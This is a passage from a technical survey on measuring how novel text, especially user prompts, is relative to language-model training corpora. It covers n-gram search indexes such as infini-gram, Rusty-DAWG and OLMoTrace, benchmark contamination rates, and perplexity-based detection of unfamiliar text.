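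The smaller index is slower to search, because the backward search handles one character at a time and each one requires several scattered disk reads. In DCLM-baseline, infini-gram mini took an average of 0.4 seconds to count a phrase of 10 characters, 2.9 seconds for 100 and 25 seconds for 1,000. Displaying a match is also slow, since the program must rebuild the surrounding text character by character. Recovering 3,000 characters from the same corpus took about 4.5 seconds, while infini-gram does this in milliseconds. These delays hardly matter when checking a few hundred benchmark questions against the web, but they would be a serious obstacle for a log of a million prompts.

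### Compacted word graphs

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) instead uses more storage to save time. Its program, Rusty-DAWG, turns the corpus into a graph in which every phrase is a path. Phrases that can continue in exactly the same ways share a node, and a stretch with only one possible continuation becomes a single edge.

To check a text, the program follows the graph one token at a time. If the next token does not continue the match, the program follows a stored link to the node for a shorter ending of the phrase matched so far and tries the token again. The search time depends on the length of the text but not on the size of the corpus.

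At each token, the program reports the longest matching suffix, the longest run of tokens that ends at that point and occurs in the corpus. In an example from Merrill and colleagues, each letter is a token, the corpus is two documents, "hello" and "world", and the text to check is "lloyd". The longest matches ending at each letter are "l", "ll", "llo", nothing and "d", with lengths 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1.

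Those five numbers are enough to calculate n-novelty for every n. An n-gram occurs in the corpus exactly when the longest match at its last token is at least n tokens long. If the text has T tokens and the match lengths are ℓ₁ to ℓ_T, then

$$n\text{-novelty} = \frac{\text{number of positions } i \ge n \text{ with } \ell_i < n}{T - n + 1}$$

For "lloyd" this gives 1/5 for single letters, 2/4 for pairs, 2/3 for triples and 2/2 for runs of four. A single pass through a prompt therefore produces the whole curve, so the researcher does not have to choose n beforehand.

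The graph takes 29 bytes per token, about four times as much as infini-gram. For the Pile's 334 billion tokens, that comes to almost 10 terabytes, which is enough to hold an infini-gram index of RedPajama, a corpus four times the size of the Pile. Merrill and colleagues divided the Pile into 30 shards and built the graphs in 24 hours on 30 machines. They stored the finished graphs on fairly slow disks and processed between 100 and 1,000 tokens per second.

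A suffix array stays fast as the corpus grows because its query time depends only on the logarithm of the corpus size. Going from the Pile to a corpus 14 times as large adds about four steps to a search of roughly 40. But storage grows in proportion to the corpus, so it is probably the more important limit at several trillion tokens.

### Finding the longest matches in a whole text

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses a suffix array to check complete chat answers from the Allen Institute's OLMo models against their training data. It highlights passages that occur word for word in that data and shows the user the documents that contain them. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the index covers the data from every training stage, a total of 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

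For each position in the answer, the program first finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs in the training data. This takes only one search per position, for the entire remainder of the answer. The training data will almost never contain all of it, so the search ends at the place in the sorted list where the remainder would belong. The suffix that shares the longest beginning with the remainder must be one of the two next to that place. In the table for "aabaca", for example, "acb" would fall between "aca" and "baca". It shares its first two letters with "aca" and none with "baca", so the longest match is "ac".

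The program does this for all positions in parallel and then discards every run that lies inside a longer one. To decide what to display, it keeps about one run for every 20 tokens of the answer, choosing those whose tokens are rarest in combination, which favors long runs with unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each run, merges overlapping runs and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the conversation. In a test with 98 conversations, whose answers averaged 458 tokens, finding the runs and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds.

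This procedure would work the same way on a prompt, because it doesn't require model-written text. In the request for a limerick about Dagny Okafor, the longest match starting at the first word might end just before the name. A researcher could calculate n-novelty from the match length at each position, as with Rusty-DAWG, except that these matches start at the position instead of ending there.

A researcher measuring prompts should use OLMoTrace's search without the rules it applies for display. Under those rules, a match cannot continue past a period or a line break, so a web page pasted into a prompt would register as many sentence-length matches, and pasted code as single lines. Favoring rare combinations of words, as OLMoTrace does, would also distort an average.

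Search time can be estimated from the figures that Liu, Blanton and colleagues give. Each token requires about 40 search steps in each of 12 shards, and each step takes two disk reads, for a total of about 960 reads. Their disks can perform 80,000 reads per second, enough for about 83 tokens. At that rate, a prompt of 69.5 tokens, the average in LMSYS-Chat-1M, takes less than a second, and a million such prompts take about ten days. A single prompt of 700,000 characters, like the longest in WildChat, would take around half an hour.

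Liu, Blanton and colleagues caution that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's answer. Similarly, a match for a prompt shows that its wording is in the training data, but the model may have retained nothing from the matching document.

### What changes the count before the search begins

Researchers can search the same corpus for the same phrase and get different counts because they prepared the text differently. Infini-gram finds a phrase only where the tokenizer split the corpus text into the same tokens as the phrase. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation gives the example of "University of Washington", which has 2,349,754 matches in RedPajama. The tokenizer turns the phrase into three tokens, each with a mark for the space before the word. Where the name follows an opening parenthesis, no space precedes it, so the first token may be different and the search may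 miss it. Each tokenizer also needs its own index, and Liu, Min and colleagues had to build three to test several families of models. Seven tokens can cover different amounts of text in different indexes, so n-novelty figures from different indexes are not strictly comparable.

Infini-gram mini avoids this problem by indexing the text as raw bytes, which also lets a query begin or end mid-word. A search for "he sorted" will also find "she sorted" unless the researcher puts a space in front. Match lengths are in characters instead of tokens. Xu and colleagues searched for benchmark questions using runs of 50 characters, or roughly ten tokens in English.

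Spelling and punctuation can greatly change the number of exact matches. In FineWeb-Edu, Yoneda and colleagues found 838 occurrences of "olympics gold medalist", 456 with the British spelling "medallist" and 95,816 of "olympic gold medalist". "Importance of the machine learning" occurred 103 times, and another 14 times with a comma after "importance". The more natural "importance of machine learning" occurred 12,662 times, but an exact search for the version with the comma would find none of these.

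Capital letters have a similar effect. Queries are case-sensitive according to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, and Vu and colleagues also left capitals unchanged in Koala. People who use chatbots often type in lowercase, leave out punctuation and misspell words, so an exact search will tend to exaggerate how new their prompts are. Converting both the prompts and the corpus to lowercase would remove part of the error, but it requires a new index. Converting only the prompts would increase the error, because they would no longer match names and the beginnings of sentences. An exact search will also miss a phrase if the page's text has a line break where the prompt has a space.

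Joining documents without a separator can create phrases that appear in none of them. For example, "hello" and "world" would become "helloworld", which contains "low". Infini-gram and infini-gram mini both prevent this by inserting a special marker between documents. Messages in a conversation log also need to be kept separate, because joining them creates n-grams that run from one message into the next, and most of these will count as new. Special markers that a chat program adds around each message would also break up matches with ordinary web text.

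Duplicate documents inflate a phrase's count but don't change whether it occurs at all. If a study classifies a phrase as familiar only when it occurs at least ten times, ten copies of a single page containing it are enough. Vu and colleagues avoided most of this inflation by removing near-duplicates first, while Merrill and colleagues indexed the Pile with its duplicates because the models in their study had trained on that version. Keeping duplicates is better for estimating how often a model processed a phrase, while removing them is better for estimating how many separate sources used it. Even without duplicates, a phrase can have more matches than documents containing it. In an infini-gram mini index of 1.36 billion news articles, described in the University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world*, a term that appears twice in one article counts twice.

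Many very common n-grams are formatting. Elazar and colleagues found that the most frequent 10-gram in the Pile is a dash repeated ten times. In C4, the question mark repeated ten times occurs about 9 million times. A row of dashes used as a divider will therefore make a prompt look more familiar than its wording is, unless the researcher excludes punctuation.

Whether a phrase counts as new can depend on which corpus is searched. Vu and colleagues searched their collection for "plastic bags floating in the ocean", an answer from the benchmark OpenBookQA. They found it four times in the Pile's web pages, twice each in Wikipedia and Reddit, and once each in a news collection and another web collection. It did not appear in the remaining six sources, which include two collections of books, so a study that searched only the books would have counted it as new.

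Searching several corpora finds more matches, but adding their counts together is reliable only if the corpora do not overlap. RedPajama includes a copy of C4, so adding the counts from the two indexes counts every match in C4 twice.

If researchers have indexed only part of a model's training data, the n-novelty they measure is an upper bound on n-novelty relative to all of it, because searching the rest could only turn up more matches. This bound is not guaranteed when they use an open corpus as a proxy for a closed one, because the proxy may contain pages that the developer never used.

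## How much text has an exact match in the corpus

Almost every two-token sequence in a new document already occurs in a web-scale corpus, but ten-token sequences almost never do. Researchers have measured this mostly on documents written after a corpus was complete, benchmark questions and model-generated text, and very little on prompts from real users.

### Human writing from after the corpus was built

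To find out how new ordinary writing is, Merrill and colleagues took 500 documents from Dolma, all Reddit posts or scientific papers written after the Pile's data collection ended. They compared the first 1,000 tokens of each with the Pile's 334 billion and measured n-novelty, the share of n-grams that don't appear in the Pile. This share never falls as n increases, because every part of a matching phrase also matches. Only 5 percent of the 2-grams were new, compared with 98 percent of the 10-grams and essentially all the 100-grams. The longest matching suffix averaged 4.74 tokens, so at a typical position the Pile contains the last four or five tokens in that order but no longer matching sequence ending there. The longest match in the sample was 66 tokens.

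The Pile's own validation set overlapped much more with the training portion than the later documents did. The Pile's builders set the validation documents aside so that researchers could test models on them. A quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training portion, 13.6 percent shared a run of 100, and 2.4 percent matched from beginning to end. The longest matching suffix averaged 29.94 tokens, more than six times the figure for the later documents.

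A small number of copies accounts for much of that average. If all 1,000 tokens of a document match, its suffix lengths run from 1 to 1,000 and average about 500, so the 2.4 percent of documents that match completely add 12 tokens to the mean. The Pile has many duplicates, and setting a document aside doesn't remove its copies from the training portion, so held-out documents are a poor substitute for new ones.

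### Why a second study found longer matches

Liu, Min and colleagues also took 50 documents from each source in the Pile's validation set and reported a median "effective n" of 7 and a mean of 9.1. Effective n is one more than the length of the longest matching suffix, because it also counts the next token. The matches themselves therefore had a median length of 6 tokens and a mean of 8.1, which is far below 29.94 but well above 4.74.

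The first gap is mostly due to decontamination. Before building their index, Liu, Min and colleagues removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the validation and test sets, so most of the complete copies were gone.

A little of the second gap comes from the difference in tokenizers. Llama 2's tokenizer split the decontaminated Pile into 360 billion tokens, while the one Merrill and colleagues used split the full Pile into 334 billion. The same passage therefore has at least 8 percent more tokens in the infini-gram study, which would turn an average of 4.74 into about 5.1. The remaining three-token gap probably comes from the choice of text. Sampling equally from every source gives more weight to code and other formulaic material than a sample of Reddit posts and papers does. Some shared passages will also have survived the filter.

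Even short matches provide a good deal of information about the next token. For each position, Liu, Min and colleagues looked up the longest match and checked how the corpus continued it. At 47 percent of positions, the actual next token made up more than half of those continuations. Where the effective n was 16 or more, this happened over 75 percent of the time. A document made up almost entirely of new 10-grams can therefore still be predictable from the corpus, token by token.

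Exact matches are also easier for a trained model to predict. Merrill and colleagues tested Pythia-12B, an open model trained on the Pile, on validation documents. For n-grams longer than ten tokens, its loss on the last token was about half as large when the training data contained the whole n-gram. Some of this difference may arise because recurring phrases are easier to complete.

### How long a match can be by chance

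Long matches are rare because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every token. Suppose no token in a new text has a probability above q, given the tokens before it. Then the probability that n tokens of that text match a particular n-gram in the corpus is at most qⁿ. A corpus of N tokens contains at most N n-grams, so the probability of matching any of them is at most Nqⁿ.

Some tokens are practically forced, such as the end of a well-known name. In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues allow for this by assuming that only a share r of the tokens is uncertain. If each uncertain token carries at least ℓ bits of information, so that q = 2^(−ℓ), the bound becomes

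$$P(\text{match}) \le N \cdot 2^{-r\ell n}$$

They set ℓ to 1.8 bits, based on the lowest losses that models had achieved on the Pile, and r to 0.9. That gives 1.62 bits per token. The bound falls to 1 when

$$n = \frac{\log_2 N}{1.62} = \frac{38.3}{1.62} \approx 23.6$$

Beyond about 23 tokens, then, a given passage should have no chance match in a corpus the size of the Pile. Each additional token divides the bound by about three, so for 30 tokens it is already below one in a thousand. (The last line of the appendix prints a different exponent, which would give 19.6 tokens. The line before it gives 23.6 and agrees with the main text.)

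A larger corpus raises the limit very little. Multiplying the corpus size N by ten adds log₂10, or 3.3 bits, which is about two tokens. For a corpus of five trillion tokens, the limit is around 26 tokens.

The limit also depends on the length of the text being checked, because a longer text has more chances to match. For a text of T tokens, T multiplies N inside the logarithm. The 500 later documents have up to 500,000 tokens in total, so their longest chance match should be about 35 tokens. The actual maximum was 66 tokens, which suggests that at least one document contained a quotation or some boilerplate. For a log of a million prompts of the average length in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the limit would be about 40 tokens.

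These figures are rough because the derivation requires a ceiling on the probability of each uncertain token, and 1.8 bits is an average. In a software license, for example, nearly every token is predictable for dozens of tokens in a row. Merrill and colleagues call the assumption "possibly strong".

The bound is much too generous for short phrases. It allows matches of up to 23 tokens, but 98 percent of 10-grams in new writing have no match in the corpus. This is probably because the first few tokens of a phrase have little context before them and carry far more than 1.8 bits each. Nearly anything a person writes will be almost entirely new at n = 13 or above, so an n-novelty of 98 or 99 percent at those lengths doesn't mark a prompt as unusual. A lower value is more informative, because it usually means that the text and the corpus share a source.

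### Overlap rules for benchmarks

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) surveys the rules that developers have used to decide how much overlap with the training data counts as benchmark contamination. The most common rule, binary overlap, flags a test item if any of its n-grams occurs in the training data. Jaccard overlap is the share of the item's n-grams that occur there, so it equals one minus n-novelty. Token overlap is the share of the item's tokens that lie inside a matching n-gram.

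The rules can give very different results for the same item. Suppose a 20-token question shares exactly one 13-gram with the corpus. Binary overlap flags the question. Its Jaccard overlap is only 12.5 percent, because just one of its eight 13-grams matches. Its token overlap is 65 percent, because the match covers 13 of its 20 tokens.

OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words when it trained GPT-3, and 13 is still a common choice. Thirteen words are roughly 17 tokens, short enough that some runs will match by chance in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. A rule that flags any item with a single 13-word match will therefore flag some items that have no copy in the corpus.

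For each item, Xu and colleagues took every 50-character run that begins at the start of a word and used infini-gram mini to calculate what share of these runs occurs in the corpus. They labeled an item "clean" if the share was below 20 percent, "suspicious" from 20 up to 80 percent, and "dirty" at 80 percent or above. The thresholds come from Meta's work on Llama 2. A single 50-character match is weak evidence that the corpus contains the item, but an item can reach 80 percent only if the corpus contains most of it in long unbroken stretches.

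This makes a question unlikely to be labeled "dirty" by accident, but a small edit can remove the label. A question of 30 five-letter words has 22 such runs, and changing one word near the middle breaks nine of them. The share of matching runs falls from 100 to 59 percent, so a nearly perfect copy counts only as suspicious. Rewording the whole question would hide the copy completely, a problem discussed in a later section.

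### How many benchmark questions are on the web

Xu and colleagues applied the rule to the test sets of 24 benchmarks, sampling about 1,000 items from the larger ones. They searched for the passage in reading tests and for the question in most others. The table shows the percentage of dirty items for some of these benchmarks in the Pile, DCLM-baseline and two Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025.

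| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-05 | Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
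| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The age of each corpus explains part of the pattern. The Pile's text ends in 2020, so it could not include copies of the AIME 2024 problems. Some of those problems were online by early 2025, although 10 percent of a 30-question test is only three questions. Size and selection also matter. DCLM-baseline draws on about a decade of crawls and keeps the pages that look most useful, which probably favors educational sites with quizzes.

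The dirty rate for SQuAD is 2.7 percent in one of the two 2025 snapshots and 33.0 percent in the other. A single crawl collects only some of the web's pages, so a study that searches one snapshot can easily miss a benchmark that is widely available. For the same reason, a zero in the table doesn't mean that the benchmark is absent from the web. The search would also miss any copy with different capitalization.

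A matching question compromises a benchmark more if the answer appears with it. Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the matching documents. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6 percent of the dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the same format as the benchmark, and 10.9 percent appeared without it. In the first snapshot, the figures were 58 and 30.2 percent. Only 1 to 3 percent were false alarms, generally very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a commonsense test, matched a line of unrelated dialogue.

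Researchers publish benchmark items, and others copy them into papers, blogs and quiz sites, but most users' prompts are never published. The rates in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary prompts, though they do apply when someone pastes a test question into a chatbot.

### Text written by models

Users often paste model-written text into their prompts, and agents read a lot of it. This text tends to match a corpus more closely than human writing does. Merrill and colleagues had Pythia-12B write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt and compared them with the Pile.

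| Text | New 10-grams | Mean longest matching suffix | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, written after the Pile | 98% | 4.74 | 66 |
| Pythia-12B, standard sampling | 93% | 6.19 | 376 |
| Pythia-12B, temperature 0.5 | 71% | 14.22 | 983 |

Lowering the temperature setting makes the program favor the model's most probable tokens more strongly. Standard sampling reversed the result for very short phrases. Eight percent of the model's 2-grams were new, compared with 5 percent in the human text. Many of the long matches were boilerplate, such as a 64-token stretch of the Apache software license that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

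*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) compared people with chat models using the Creativity Index. The index is built from L-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that are not part of any matching run of L or more words. L-uniqueness equals one minus token overlap, counted in words, and can differ considerably from n-novelty. In the earlier example, the corpus is "hello" and "world" and the text is "lloyd". The only matching run of three letters is "llo", which covers three of the five letters, so L-uniqueness is 2/5, while n-novelty is 2/3. The Creativity Index adds up L-uniqueness for every L from a chosen minimum upward, so a text scores highly if its words stop matching at small values of L.

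The reference corpus was RedPajama, with 900 million web documents. The human texts were passages from novels, popular modern poems and famous speeches. Five models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat, continued human works from their opening sentences. When only exact matches were counted, the human texts scored an average of 66.2 percent higher than the models' texts. The difference was 52.2 percent for novels, 31.1 percent for poetry and 115.3 percent for speeches. Instructions such as "be bold and creative" made no significant difference to ChatGPT's score. Training on human preferences lowered models' scores by an average of 30.1 percent.

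When scoring each human work, Lu and colleagues had to exclude documents that copied, quoted or cited it. Otherwise a famous speech, which is all over the web, would score zero. The exclusion also removes pages that borrowed a speaker's phrases, which may raise the human scores somewhat. The writers were also mostly professionals, whereas a person typing a question into a chatbot is not trying to be original.

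When Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases as matches, the human advantage in novels grew from 52.2 to 102.5 percent. Some of the models' new wording closely resembled text already on the web, so an exact search made their text look more original than it was.

Long copied passages are nonetheless rare in answers to everyday requests. *Mimir* (2026), which describes a small model trained on permissively usable data, searched 141 million training documents for passages from the model's answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English. The search found only two matches of 50 or more tokens, both in English.

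### Evidence on real user prompts

No one appears to have published the share of real prompts, or of their n-grams, that occur word for word in a pretraining corpus. That measurement would settle how new the wording of deployment inputs is, and several studies have measured something close to it.

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) took 72,839 English exchanges from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and searched a large body of web text for passages of at least 50 characters that matched the replies. The same search could have been run on the prompts, but the study was about whether models copy, so it used the prompts mainly to discount words that a reply had repeated from the user. It also left out exchanges with replies under 500 characters, which would exclude many quick questions.

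Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, did check user prompts against OLMo 2's training data, but they did so to build a test of membership inference, which is guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. They needed text that OLMo 2's developers had not used, and took some of it from unused parts of WildChat. They built an infini-gram index of the full training data, from pretraining through post-training, and rejected any candidate text that shared 20 percent or more of its 13-grams with that data.

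The paper's account of the filtering gives overlap only for the WildChat candidates that passed this filter. It does not give the share that failed, which would have been valuable. Among the roughly 110 prompts that passed for each model size, an average of 0.04 percent of 13-grams occurred in the training data. The average was about 3 percent for the model-written answers paired with those prompts, and 4.84 percent for a separate set of complete WildChat conversations, which include the replies.

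The 0.04 percent figure fits the expectation that people's own wording is almost entirely new at 13 tokens, but the filter guaranteed a low number. If the filter had removed one prompt in ten, and those prompts had matched completely, the average for all prompts would be about 10 percent. The training data also included some 100,000 WildChat conversations, so the filter could remove a templated prompt because another copy of the template was in the post-training data, even if nothing like it was on the web.

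The filter rejected all the held-out arXiv papers and all the held-out mathematical proofs and code from a collection called Algebraic Stack. This may be because other parts of the training data contain copies of the same documents, or because technical files share a lot of standard notation. A user who uploads a published paper may therefore be sending text that the model's developers already had.

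Other studies compare prompts with one another. Naous and colleagues removed near-duplicates from WildChat, split the users into training and test groups, and found a 7-gram overlap of 4.19 percent between the two groups' opening prompts. This suggests that people seldom phrase requests in the same words, but a web-scale corpus is far larger than a few hundred thousand conversations and would contain many more of the prompts' 7-grams.

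Some entire prompts recur. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports high rates of exact duplicates within each month on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models, and substantial rates between months. Many of these are presumably greetings, stock test questions and other short messages.

Short messages are also likely to match a web corpus in full. Yoneda and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro write 400 English search queries, 70 percent of them five tokens or shorter, and searched FineWeb-Edu for exact matches. 23 of the queries, or 5.8 percent, had none. A model wrote these queries, so they probably contain fewer typos and private names than real ones.

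A prompt of 69.5 tokens, the average in LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains about 60 10-grams. If its wording were as novel as that of the post-cutoff Reddit posts and papers, a rough estimate is that one of those 60 would occur in the Pile. A corpus ten times as large would contain somewhat more of them, but the typical match would probably be less than two tokens longer.

That average would hide large differences between prompts. A request in the user's own words might have no 10-gram in the corpus, while one with a pasted news article could match for hundreds of tokens. The share of prompt tokens inside long matches would be more informative. In a log of a million average prompts, a minimum match length of about 40 tokens would exclude nearly all chance matches and leave mostly quotations, templates and pasted documents.

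## Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliar text

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and researchers often treat a high value as a sign that the text differs from the model's training data. Unlike searching for phrases, computing perplexity requires only the model, not a copy of the corpus.

### Loss and perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program can run the model over a finished text and record the probability of each token that actually followed. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of that probability. For a text of T tokens, the average loss L and the perplexity are

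$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{L}$$

Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and powers of e, which produce the same perplexity.

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. Their losses are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, which average 1.75 bits and give a perplexity of about 3.4. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains a perplexity of k as the uncertainty of choosing among k equally likely options. This text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among three or four equally likely tokens.

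Perplexities from models with different tokenizers are not comparable, because longer tokens are harder to predict. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, scored Wikipedia articles from 2023 with two models of similar size. The loss was 2.75 bits per token for Qwen-7B and 2.31 for Llama-2-7B, equivalent to perplexities of 6.7 and 5.0. But Qwen's tokenizer split the articles into 14 percent fewer tokens, and the two models' losses per byte differed by only 3 percent. Many studies therefore report bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the text's length in bytes. The total loss is also almost exactly the size to which a program could compress the text using the model's predictions, so a compression rate is another way to report the same quantity.

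Perplexity is quick to compute and doesn't need a terabyte-sized index. It also gives useful results for text without exact matches, since a paraphrase of common material can be easy to predict even if all its 10-grams are new. However, a high score doesn't show what is missing from the corpus. Computing perplexity also requires the probabilities of the tokens in the user's text, which a service that returns only answers doesn't provide.

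### Unpredictable text and unfamiliar text

Some text would be hard to predict even for a perfect model. As *Know Your Limits* (2025) observes, a writer has some freedom in how to continue most passages, so language has an entropy above zero. Entropy here means the loss that would remain with the best possible predictions. If P is the true distribution of a kind of text and Q is the distribution that the model predicts, the expected loss is

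$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[-\log_2 Q(x)\right] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

H(P) is the entropy. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities. Only this term can reflect a difference between the text and the training data, but it also includes errors that occur because the model is small or badly trained. Perplexity combines the two terms, and one score from one model isn't enough to separate them.

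Text of a familiar kind can still have high perplexity. Each random digit in an order number adds at least 3.3 bits of loss on average, however many order numbers were in the training data. The name Dagny Okafor in the limerick request would also have a high loss, at least the first time it occurred, although requests for verses about named people are ordinary.

Text can be new and still have a low perplexity. Tomorrow's weather bulletin may contain many phrases that no one has published, but if it follows a standard form, most of its tokens are easy to predict. Repetition also lowers perplexity. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-2 had a perplexity of 25.4 on web text held out from the experiment, and explains that highly repetitive text scores far below that value and text close to noise scores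 far above it. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) shows that a text generator's average score keeps improving as more of its output collapses into a single very probable passage. A prompt with the same line pasted 500 times would have a low perplexity even if that line were nowhere on the web.

Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the first tokens of any text have little context. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) found that sentences generally had lower perplexity with surrounding text than on their own. A six-word question and a page on the same subject therefore need different cutoffs.

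Spelling and punctuation also affect perplexity. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on Chinese texts written before 1840, from transcriptions that had no quotation marks and mostly used certain variants of some characters. Liu then tested it on passages from two histories of events up to 1820. Its loss was 1.5 percent higher than that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger general model. After Liu converted the passages to the conventions of the training text, its loss was 7 percent lower than Qwen's.

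The language of a prompt can affect its perplexity more than its content does, as in a phrase search. If a model's training text was mostly English, a routine question in Finnish may have higher perplexity than a very strange one in English.

### Perplexity as a detector of foreign text

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether perplexity could identify inputs from outside a model's training domain. They trained one model to summarize BBC articles and another to translate English into French, then gave both models text from other sources. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example from another source scores higher than a randomly chosen example from the training domain. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The table compares perplexity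 with a score based on the model's internal state, using results from the summarization model.

| Source of the inputs | AUC, perplexity | AUC, relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.828 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.930 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Forum conversations | 0.800 | 0.997 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.999 |

The AUC for CNN and Daily Mail was below 0.5, which means that these out-of-domain articles usually had lower perplexities than the BBC articles. The overlap was even greater in translation, where perplexity had an AUC below 0.5 on six of nine test sets and no higher than 0.657 on the others.

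However, these perplexities measure how predictable the models' own summaries and translations were given the inputs, not how predictable the inputs were. The summarization model sometimes summarized a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that could easily have a low perplexity. The experiment is therefore good evidence against judging an input's novelty by the model's confidence in its answer, but weaker evidence about the perplexity of prompts.

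Ren and colleagues' alternative represents each input by an embedding z, the average of the model's internal states over the input's tokens. They fit a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the embeddings of the training inputs and measured the Mahalanobis distance from it:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training inputs vary little. They then subtracted the input's distance, measured the same way, from a second distribution fitted to general web text from C4. A positive result means the input is closer to general web text than to the model's own domain. This works for a model with a narrow domain, but for a model trained on the web, the two distributions would be nearly the same and the difference between the distances would give little information.

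Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) got better results from perplexity in *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, where they used it to score the inputs directly. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, each on one narrow collection of text, and tested whether text from outside that collection had higher perplexity. Models trained from scratch had AUCs of 0.917, 0.966 and 0.991 on three test sets, slightly better than the 0.898, 0.927 and 0.987 of a pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same examples. Wu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model may already have been trained on text like the outside examples. Current web-scale models are a more extreme case, because their training data includes some of almost every kind of text.

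### Corrections for predictability

One correction is to score the same text with two models. Its entropy is the same for both, so it cancels out of the difference between their expected losses:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_A - L_B\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_A) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_B)$$

Random digits have almost no effect on the score because both models assign them about the same probability. The score depends on how the two models differ, so the choice of the second model determines what it measures.

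In *What's New in My Data?*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) subtracted a text's log-probability under the pretrained model from its log-probability under the fine-tuned one. They used this difference, a log-likelihood ratio, to find what a fine-tuning dataset contains that the pretraining corpus lacks. In one test, 90 percent of the fine-tuning examples came from RedPajama, the pretraining corpus, and the rest were Wikipedia articles in ten languages that the corpus largely lacked. They report that the score distinguished novel from familiar examples more reliably than existing methods.

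The same method could be used on a conversation log. When Naous and colleagues trained a base model on WildChat messages, its loss on other users' messages dropped by 4.1 bits per token. Sorting messages by how much their loss dropped would show what is common in prompts but rare on the web. This ranking would miss a prompt unlike both the web and the other prompts, because training on the log would hardly lower its loss.

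Another correction divides the loss by the text's compressed length. A program such as gzip has no training data and shortens a text by finding strings that repeat within it. Dividing by compressed length therefore partly corrects for text that has a high loss because it is random or a low loss because it is repetitive. But gzip doesn't measure the same kind of predictability as a language model. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), model-written text had a lower GPT-2 perplexity than human text (30.2 versus 40.0), but gzip compressed it less, to 58.7 percent of its original size versus 54.1 percent for human text. Dividing by compressed length would therefore widen the difference between the two kinds of text.

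A third approach averages only the most surprising tokens. In the four-token example, the most surprising token alone has a loss of 3 bits, or a perplexity of 8. This approach helps with long prompts, where a new product's name may be only a few tokens out of 2,000 and barely change the overall average. But typos and order numbers are also surprising, so the score gives them more weight too. Researchers use both compressed length and the most surprising tokens to guess whether a text was in the training data, as the next section describes.

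### Text written after the training data ends

Researchers can also test perplexity on text too recent to be in the corpus. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 releases of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained new three-billion-parameter models with cutoffs about two years apart, each using only the text available by its cutoff. They compared each model with one trained on data from the whole period, to correct for text from some months being harder to predict.

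The earlier models' perplexity on pages from later months averaged 18 percent higher for the general web, 11 percent for news sites and 7 percent for Wikipedia. These averages include months that were years after a model's training data ended. Some of the gap exists because the models with earlier cutoffs also trained on fewer tokens.

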